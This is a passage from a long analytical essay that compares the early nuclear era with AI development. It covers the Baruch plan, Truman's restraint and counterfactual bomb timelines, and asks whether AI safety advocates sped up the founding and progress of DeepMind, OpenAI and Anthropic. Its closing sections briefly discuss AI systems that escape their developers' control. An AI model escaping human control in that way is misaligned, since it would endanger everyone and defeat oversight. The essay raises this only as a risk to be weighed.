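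The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, made the most careful case. One listener recalled him arguing that two nuclear powers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war, and that the United States could prevent it only by attacking first. Let *P* be the harm of a war now, *W* the harm of a later nuclear war, and *q* the chance that the later war happens. Even if attacking removed all risk of the later war, it would reduce the expected harm only if

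*P* < *qW*.

Russell took *q*, the chance of a later war, to be close to 1. On that assumption, almost any immediate war was better than waiting. If *q* was only one in five, an immediate war had to be less than a fifth as bad as the later one to be the better choice. Nobody in 1948 had seen two nuclear powers coexist, so nobody could estimate *q* with much confidence.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. In a war, the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and millions of Soviet citizens would have died. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. Many officials thought that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war.

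Another reason was that American officials overestimated how long their monopoly would last. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, and many officials opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have led to war. Public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended.

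In this case, better foresight might have made the world more dangerous. Franck's committee expected a rival bomb in three or four years, while Groves expected one in twenty. If officials in Washington had believed the committee, the generals could have argued that time was running out.

The monopoly affected American diplomacy. Some officials called the bomb "the winning weapon" and expected it to make the Soviets give way. Byrnes was one of them until he found that it wasn't helping in negotiations. In December 1945 he took a modified version of Bush's plan for international control to Moscow. The bomb seems to have made American officials complacent more than aggressive. Most were confident of staying ahead for a decade, so they saw little need to give anything up to prevent an arms race.

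### Truman and the norm against use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and recent scholarship gives Truman some of the credit. Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, as summarised in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross 2026), that Truman inherited a project that ran without his direction and took little part in the decision to bomb Japan. He probably believed that Hiroshima was a military target rather than a city full of civilians, and the second bomb seems to have surprised him. The day after Nagasaki he ordered a halt, citing the horror of killing so many people, and reserved the decision on any further atomic attack for himself. The order mattered because, by Ord's account, more plutonium bombs were due at intervals of about ten days.

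After the war Truman resisted pressure to give the military custody of the bombs. During the Korean War he handed over a small number, though only he could still order an atomic attack. Around the same time he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, whose words and actions had alarmed him. Wellerstein thinks the transfer and the dismissal were part of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed support for the military while getting rid of its most popular general.

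The Korean War was an early test of American restraint. Truman did not use the bomb, although the United States had more than a hundred by 1949 and neither North Korea nor China had any. Neither country could have responded with a nuclear attack of its own, though their Soviet ally had recently tested a bomb. Truman's revulsion after Hiroshima and Nagasaki plausibly explains part of his restraint.

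Ord estimates that the Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people within five months and 200,000 within five years, and that the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many. He reports that most atomic scientists who considered the question expected the bombings to set a precedent for using such weapons, whereas Teller hoped they would serve as a warning. Ord presumes they did both and doesn't know which effect was stronger.

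Ross finds Wellerstein persuasive on Truman but would have liked more evidence that Truman influenced later presidents. If Wellerstein is right, restraint also depended heavily on one man's reaction to what he had authorised. Nobody could have counted on that reaction in 1942, when Truman was a senator and the Army was taking over the project. It therefore helps explain why the American monopoly turned out as well as it did, but it is only a weak reason to have expected such a monopoly to be safe.

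### Two American plans and a Soviet one

The United States could offer to give up its bombs only because it had them. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how international control might operate. Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the work, and Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the plan.

The consultants thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", which the consultants wrongly believed would make it useless for bombs.

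The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would start far ahead. This would give countries some protection against a breakdown without relying on punishment, which the report deliberately left out. The present-day Los Alamos laboratory (LANL) notes that the scheme depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

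Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and changed it in several ways before he went to the United Nations in June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plants | The Authority owns all mining, refining and production of bomb materials. | The Authority manages only dangerous activities. Private firms can mine and refine. | No international ownership. |
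| First steps | Both sides disclose their facilities in stages. | A survey of Soviet resources. | A ban on atomic weapons. |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end. | Given up at the end. | Destroyed within three months. |
| Violations | No set penalties. | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto. | Penalties under each country's own laws. The veto stays. |

Baruch did offer to give up the whole American stockpile, but only once the Authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviets would have had to reveal their uranium resources long before that. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The United States could have withdrawn halfway through, keeping all its bombs and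 the information it wanted.

Baruch made abolishing the veto his main demand. According to Atomic Archive, he wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, so that no great power could block penalties against itself. Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong issue, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would hardly affect that decision.

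The commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, the plan had no chance of being adopted. OSTI's *international control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations over international control would have failed for any one of several reasons. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, and would have brought foreigners into a closed dictatorship. The American army was shrinking, so American officials relied on the bomb to defend Europe. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

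Soviet records, some of which Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin was at least willing to talk about inspection. In November 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved within two days. However, a scientific adviser had warned Molotov weeks earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway points out that Stalin's crash programme was already under way and that the proposals don't show he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

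Other scholars put more of the blame on Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the view that Baruch deliberately wrote a plan the Soviets would refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recent study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. This is compatible with Holloway's account, because the plan may have been one that no Soviet leader could sensibly accept, and Stalin may have been unwilling to accept even a better one.

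The historians disagree more about what would have happened with different leaders. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this one of several distant possibilities. Another is that the two countries might have found a balanced bargain more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. The American monopoly ruled out that kind of bargain. It gave the United States something to offer but also made any sequence of steps look unfair to one side.

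The chance to offer international control of nuclear weapons therefore had some value, but not much. If Stalin would have refused any plan, even a better one than Baruch's could not have prevented the arms race.

### Another country first

The worst alternative would have been a monopoly held by a dictatorship at war. Germany had only a small chance of achieving one, and by the middle of 1942 almost none. Japan lacked uranium and had not seriously tried to build the factories needed to make a bomb. The remaining alternatives were Britain and the Soviet Union.

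For Britain to be first, the United States would have had to stay out, and the British government would have had to pay for the separation plant. This was unlikely during the war, because Britain had more urgent uses for its industry, but fairly plausible afterwards. A British monopoly would probably have been about as safe as the American one, because an elected government closely allied with Washington would have held it. Churchill had rejected Bohr's proposal to approach the Russians, so a British offer of international control might not have come any sooner.

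A Soviet monopoly requires less plausible assumptions. Britain and the United States would both have had to neglect the bomb for perhaps a decade after the war, even though the MAUD report had told both governments that it was practicable. Stalin would also have had to pay for a huge project without the two things that actually made him hurry, which were proof that the bomb worked and fear of the American one.

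A Soviet monopoly on the bomb could have been very dangerous. According to historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects, and he did not have to answer to war-weary voters. But in the late 1940s the American military generally believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war.

The most obvious benefit of the United States having the bomb first was avoiding a hostile monopoly, though this benefit is easy to exaggerate. An American monopoly was very probably safer than a Soviet one would have been. But if the United States had not built the bomb in 1945, a Soviet monopoly probably would not have followed.

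### How much earlier the bomb came

Other countries' programmes offer a rough check on Belfield's suggestion that the wartime project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

| Country | First test | What helped it in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Stolen designs, the Smyth Report and proof from Hiroshima |
| Britain | October 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and the same proof |
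| France | February 1960 | Knowledge that three other countries had succeeded |
| China | October 1964 | Knowledge that four other countries had succeeded |

Britain took about seven years to build a bomb after restarting its project in 1945. It would have had less experience to draw on without Los Alamos, and less reason to spend the money if Hiroshima had not been bombed. But it already had the MAUD report and a development programme, and might not have waited for somebody else to succeed. A British bomb in the early or mid-1950s seems a fair guess. In the rough illustration of a Soviet crash programme starting in 1950, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1956 or 1957, assuming nobody else had built one first.

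The United States would hardly have ignored the subject either. It had the largest industry and many of the best physicists, and it wanted reactors for ships. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans could have finished a bomb before the war ended without British help. Working quickly was also expensive, because the Americans developed several ways of making bomb material at once in case some failed. A peacetime government could have tried them one at a time.

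A delay of five to ten years therefore looks reasonable, so Belfield's decade is possible but near the upper end. It also assumes that the United States never expanded its programme in 1941 and 1942. Ruzza considers a later turning point, in May 1945, when Germany's surrender removed many scientists' main motive. He thinks work on the bomb was by then so advanced that it would probably have been built anyway after some delay. Even a mass resignation at Los Alamos would probably not have postponed it to the mid-1950s.

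### A first bomb in the 1950s

Belfield's hope for international control without Stalin depends on the first bomb arriving more than seven and a half years later than it did, because Stalin died on 5 March 1953. A delay that long is plausible, but so is a British or American bomb in 1951 or 1952, when Stalin was still in power and could have responded.

A delay might also have led several countries to build bombs at about the same time, because the work was getting easier. Ord gives the example of centrifuges, which the wartime projects struggled to use for separating uranium isotopes. Small Soviet and American teams succeeded after the war with fairly minor improvements, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A programme that started in the 1950s might therefore have cost far less than the one at Oak Ridge, and more governments could have afforded it.

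The actual test dates do not suggest that every country would have finished a bomb at about the same time. France and China tested their first bombs years after the others, even though they knew a bomb could be built. Without Hiroshima, each government would also have faced the doubts that held back Germany and Japan. The most likely near tie is between the Soviet Union and either Britain or the United States, because Soviet spies had been reading British secrets since 1941 and could have kept the Soviet program close behind.

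A near tie would have had advantages. Neither side would have spent four years wondering whether to attack while it still could, or had to give up a monopoly to reach an agreement. But two small arsenals can be more dangerous than one. If each side has a few bombs at known airfields, each may hope to destroy the other's in a surprise attack and fear losing its own if it waits.

The plans of 1946 also depended on conditions that might not have existed if the bomb had come later. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that governments took such radical proposals seriously because the new weapon was so spectacular and a catastrophic war had just ended. If the bomb had first arrived in 1955, the war would have been ten years in the past, and nobody would have seen an atomic bomb destroy a city. Inspecting a closed country would have been just as difficult. Stalin's successors might have been easier to negotiate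 with, but Western leaders might have felt less need to try.

Without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the first war in which a country had the bomb could also have gone differently. In 1945 only one country had atomic weapons, and it had very few. If the first use had come in a crisis over Berlin or a war in Asia, the other side might have been able to respond with its own. This doesn't justify the bombings of 1945, since a delayed bomb might never have been used at all, but it does mean that a delay would not clearly have been safer. A delay would have avoided some dangerous years, and Stalin might have been gone by the time the bomb arrived. However, governments would have had less experience with nuclear weapons, and the two sides might have been more evenly armed and more nervous at the start.

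### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, so they are only weak evidence that the actual path was safe. Even strong evidence that it was safe would not show that it was the safest path available, because nobody can observe how the others would have turned out. If the chance of nuclear war was 10% after an American monopoly and would have been 5% after a delayed bomb, the monopoly doubled the risk.

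Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how people made their decisions in the early nuclear period rather than relying on the result, because the period is in effect a single observation and one large shock could have changed its outcome. Some of those decisions carried a high risk of war. President Kennedy later put the odds during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

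## The charge that AI safety advocates sped up AI

In 2025 a journalist asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether he should worry less about AI killing everyone and more about the harm it was already doing. Yudkowsky replied that this was like telling Szilard to spend all his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers who fell ill from painting watch dials with radium. The exchange appears in *DoomsdAI*, a profile that DT Next took from The New York Times. Yudkowsky was among the first to warn about powerful AI, and he founded MIRI, which published Grace's findings on Szilard.

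Some people think he resembles Szilard in a less flattering way, because his warnings helped to create what he feared. The charge, which they extend to AI safety advocates in general, has four premises:

- Warnings about powerful AI drew founders, money and talent into building it.
- The people they drew in made AI advance faster.
- AI would not have advanced as fast without them.
- The extra speed increased the danger.

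In 2021 Alexander Berger, co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated a version of this charge from the writer Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI had been to help create two leading AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the people responsible had hardly faced the possibility. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, which Akash shared, wrote that "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", AI safety advocates had created the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human brain can. But whether advocates sped up AI depends mostly on what would have happened without them.

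### How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

As a young man, Yudkowsky wanted to build AGI himself, and he only gradually came to think that making it safe might be impossible. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its first major backer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits him only with a role in the introduction.

Few investors took AGI seriously then. According to *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Thiel liked the company partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and the field too mainstream. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 because it was short of money. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore helped when DeepMind had few alternatives, but within four years one of the world's richest companies was willing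 to buy it.

The warnings influenced OpenAI more directly. In 2015, the year he co-founded it, Sam Altman wrote a blog post about a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people, that might decide to discard the human species. NonZero Newsletter notes that he also listed a major benefit, which was that such an AI might help people upload their minds and live forever in computers. Arguing that AI could end humanity implies that it will be extremely powerful, which attracts ambitious people as well as frightening cautious ones. Harteck and Groth, who wanted funding, had sent the German War Office a similar message about uranium in 1939.

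In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. This is the same argument as the one for racing Germany to the atomic bomb, with Google as the rival. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

DT Next reports that Altman has since called Yudkowsky's influence "critical" to the founding of OpenAI and suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. The remark about OpenAI's founding is good evidence that the warnings reached its founders, since Altman was one of them. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky, because Altman was guessing about what he would otherwise have done and may have enjoyed thanking a fierce critic of his company.

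Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He writes that in the early 2010s, people worried about AI wanted above all to avoid a race, and hoped to leave DeepMind to work slowly and carefully. OpenAI's founders accepted the warning about AI but not the advice to avoid a race, and they ended that hope by competing with DeepMind.

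Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. According to Alexander, within a few months of OpenAI's language model, Google, Facebook and Anthropic all had comparable ones. Whatever its founders intended, Anthropic had become another leading competitor in the AI race.

The warnings also drew employees to AI companies. *DoomsdAI* describes regular meetings with people at the top AI companies who say, rather sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky wrote it to teach careful reasoning. Some of his readers went to work for MIRI, while others joined OpenAI and Google. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many researchers entered the field this way or established what they would have done otherwise.

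Musk's lawsuit might have produced a fuller account of the founders' motives. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit. The trial opened in April 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. The verdict therefore did not address whether OpenAI made AI more dangerous. Musk said he would appeal.

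There is good evidence that warnings about AI drew people into building it at OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for DeepMind, because its founders already wanted to build advanced AI when Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel.

### Whether AI would have advanced as fast anyway

The usual reply is that commercial demand and cheaper computing power would have produced the same systems at about the same time. Alexander gives some evidence for this, although he is arguing against OpenAI. Competitors had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, which suggests that OpenAI was not essential to the development of these systems.

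But copying is easier than going first. The Soviet project copied the American design, so its speed does not show that it would have produced a bomb in 1949 without the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's imitators may likewise have needed someone to show them what was worth copying.

DeepMind's history suggests that AI safety advocates did speed up AI. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force and engineering. Around 2019 they underestimated scaling laws, the regular way in which AI systems improve with more computing power and data, and fell behind for a while. If the leading laboratory undervalued the method that worked, OpenAI probably made large language models arrive sooner. It is hard to tell how much sooner, because Google might have corrected its mistake within a year or continued for several years with research it found more elegant.

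OpenAI's success may also have drawn people into the race who would otherwise have waited. The same commenter who blamed AI safety advocates for the race mentioned Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University who had just urged China to put everything into beating the United States to AGI. The commenter thought that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had given investors and governments a compelling reason to spend heavily on AI. Hiroshima similarly gave Stalin a compelling reason to spend heavily on a Soviet bomb.

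Commercial demand explains recent progress much better than it explains the early years. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and they did not need Yudkowsky to convince them that AI was important. In 2010 DeepMind had no comparable product to sell. The advocates therefore probably had the most influence when the field was small, and less as investment grew. Similarly, the $6,000 for Fermi's graphite paid for work that few others would fund in 1940, but was trivial compared with the sums that followed.

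People also disagree about how peaceful AI development would otherwise have been. One of Alexander's readers objected that the chipmaker Nvidia, the big technology companies and academic researchers were not among those who wanted to avoid a race in the early 2010s. A commenter on *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* likewise doubted that OpenAI had done much to damage cooperation, being sceptical of claims about what would have happened without it. Others argue that without safety-minded founders, AGI would have come from finance or from companies that cared only about profit. On that view, Yudkowsky affected who led the field more than how fast it moved.

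This evidence doesn't give a firm figure, but the advocates probably hastened AI by several months to several years. The lower end is more likely if large companies were about to discover scaling themselves.

### Whether the extra speed was dangerous

Alexander argues that OpenAI reduced the time available for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. Researchers seemed to have eight years to learn to control such a system instead of twenty. On this argument, even a chatbot that was harmless in itself could do damage by shortening that time. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, so the loss may have been much smaller than twelve years.

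OpenAI answered that society adapts better if weaker systems arrive gradually than if a powerful one arrives suddenly. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would wait after each release until people had adjusted to the system and researchers had studied it. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch another chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

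He then worked out some better arguments for speed. Research on advanced systems may be worth more than research on primitive ones, so careful developers might build a lead now and use it to slow down just before AI becomes dangerous. Fast progress now might also use up the easy improvements in software, so that later progress would depend on enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. And an early accident that frightened everyone might leave governments several years to respond instead of several months.

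A simple condition shows how much these arguments require. Suppose that going faster costs *a* years of early research and has a probability *r* of gaining *b* extra years at the end. Let one late year be worth *m* early ones. Going faster then helps only if

*r* × *b* × *m* > *a*.

If OpenAI used up twelve early years for an even chance of gaining two late ones, each late year must be worth more than twelve early years for the trade to be worthwhile. If it used up only three, each late year must be worth more than three early ones. The second case is quite plausible, so the dispute depends on how much time OpenAI really used up and whether anyone would slow down later.

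Alexander doubted that companies could keep a lead, or that they would give up profits to use that lead for safety work. The history of the bomb supports his second doubt. When British intelligence discounted the German project at the end of 1943, the Americans could have used their lead to stop and think, but they spent more on the bomb in 1944 than in any other year.

Speed also had benefits that the condition leaves out. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judges OpenAI a good influence on balance, because its products were useful and fallible enough to let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. Yudkowsky's experience fits this. He had been giving the same warning for about twenty years when he went on a podcast in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. He expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened. The following month he called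 in TIME for a complete halt to the development of powerful AI, and the article came up at a White House press briefing. The companies went on building despite this attention.

The warnings also led to much of the research that might make AI safe. *DoomsdAI* credits Yudkowsky with more or less inventing the field. If nobody had warned, AI might have arrived somewhat later, but few people would have spent the extra time learning to control it. A fair judgment has to weigh this benefit against the harm. Yudkowsky himself would give it very little weight, since in 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. Researchers who think alignment is difficult but possible should give it more, and on their view the warnings may well have done more good than harm.

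### Szilard as a model and as a warning

In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will take over AI, with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He draws a parallel with Szilard, who saw the bomb coming early when others dismissed him. As results accumulated, most scientists came to agree with Szilard, and the government then acted. Aschenbrenner expects the same to happen with AI, perhaps after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system breaking into critical computer networks.

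He oversimplifies the history. Leading British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* backed Szilard's appeals for secrecy in 1939, so scientists did not all mock and ignore them. The American government acted largely because of British calculations, not because a majority of scientists had been persuaded. Officials in Germany and Japan knew that a bomb was possible but did not build the factories. So growing agreement among experts makes a government project more likely, but he is wrong to call it inevitable.

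Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also defends a government project as the only sane option. He argues that private companies cannot keep China from stealing their systems, and that "a random CEO" should not command such a powerful weapon. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project, yet Fuchs still gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union. The project's chain of command was not reassuring either, if Wellerstein is right that Truman took little part in the decision to bomb Japan. But Truman did order a halt to the atomic bombing after Nagasaki, and no elected official has that kind of authority over a private laboratory's plans.

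Belfield draws nearly the opposite lesson. He fears that well-meaning people who work on AI safety will become convinced that a dangerous rival might reach AGI first, and will persuade their government to race. He defines such a sprint as spending about 0.4% of national income a year, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. For the United States, that was roughly $84 billion when he wrote in 2022. He thinks the most likely case is an American project prompted by fear of a Chinese one. If China turned out not to be racing, the advocates would have repeated the atomic scientists' mistake about Germany.

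Belfield recommends looking for evidence of a race before joining one. Governments could track where large computers are, what they are used for, how much rivals spend, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. Flerov read the last of these signs correctly in 1942. Belfield also warns that secrecy can let a false belief persist, and reminds scientists that governments cannot race without them.

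Aschenbrenner thinks China will probably have launched a large AGI effort by the time Washington acts, but a forecast does not meet Belfield's standard. Aschenbrenner's argument about theft partly answers this objection, because it does not require a Chinese crash programme. A rival that is far behind can still steal from the leader, as the Soviet Union did. However, the risk of theft is also a reason to hesitate before building something a rival would want to steal.

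Officials have adopted the comparison too. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A year later President Trump compared the urgency of his Genesis Mission, a government effort to use AI in science, to that of the Manhattan Project. Neither amounts to the government takeover that Aschenbrenner predicted. The law professor Dorothy Lund told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that for-profit companies were still developing the technology, "not as the part of some government-led initiative".

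In September 2026 Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

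This is some of the best evidence that safety-minded developers can shape norms, since a rival matched the commitment almost at once. Amodei could make the offer only because his company was near the front, just as the United States could offer to give up its bombs only because it had them. In both cases, competitors who are behind may suspect the leader of trying to keep its lead. A single company could also break an agreement to coordinate, as a single laboratory broke Szilard's publication pact. Evaluators might help by giving each company better information than Joliot-Curie had about whether the others were complying. But admitting evaluators is much easier than slowing down, and the essay does not undo whatever acceleration Anthropic had already caused.

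### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A wartime government | Competing companies |
| Uses before completion | Almost none | Products that the public already buys |
| What rivals could see | Very little | Released products, though not secret work or intentions |
| Main danger | Use by a government | Hostile use, and systems that escape control |

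Ord hoped in 2022 that technologies such as AI might avoid an arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. Companies have raced anyway, to win customers and investors. Their motives are less desperate than the fear of Hitler that drove work on the atomic bomb, which should make an agreement easier, but commercial competition, unlike a war, will not end with a peace treaty. Governments may also come to treat AI as a weapon, as Aschenbrenner expects.

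AI's civilian uses make it harder to judge whether acceleration was bad. Delaying the bomb by five years would have done the public very little harm, apart from any effect on the war with Japan, whereas delaying AI means waiting longer for better tutoring and new medicines. Yudkowsky accepts that these benefits are real but thinks they are not worth the risk of extinction. Somebody who put that risk at one in a thousand might reasonably disagree. Revenue from AI products also funds further development, while an unfinished bomb earned nothing, so withdrawing a few worried experts or donors will slow AI much less than it could have slowed uranium research in 1940.

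AI companies can also observe their rivals more easily. They can try each other's latest products, so they are unlikely to spend years racing a competitor that has quietly given up. Belfield's warning applies better to governments, whose plans and secret projects are less visible. But visibility can also speed up a race, because every impressive product shows other companies what is possible.

The largest difference is that a bomb does not act on its own. Britain and the United States could hope to be safer if they had it before Germany. A company or country that builds an uncontrollable AI first is in danger from its own machine, along with everybody else. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of a hostile rival winning by 20 percentage points, but that haste raises the chance of losing control by *c*. If *H* is the harm done by a hostile winner and *L* is the harm from losing control, racing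 helps only if

0.2*H* > *cL*.

If losing control would be ten times as bad, racing does more harm than good once haste raises the risk of losing control by more than two percentage points. These numbers are invented too, but Compton made the same kind of comparison in 1942, when he preferred Nazi rule to even a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists could settle that question by calculation before they went on, but nobody can yet calculate whether a superintelligence would stay under control.
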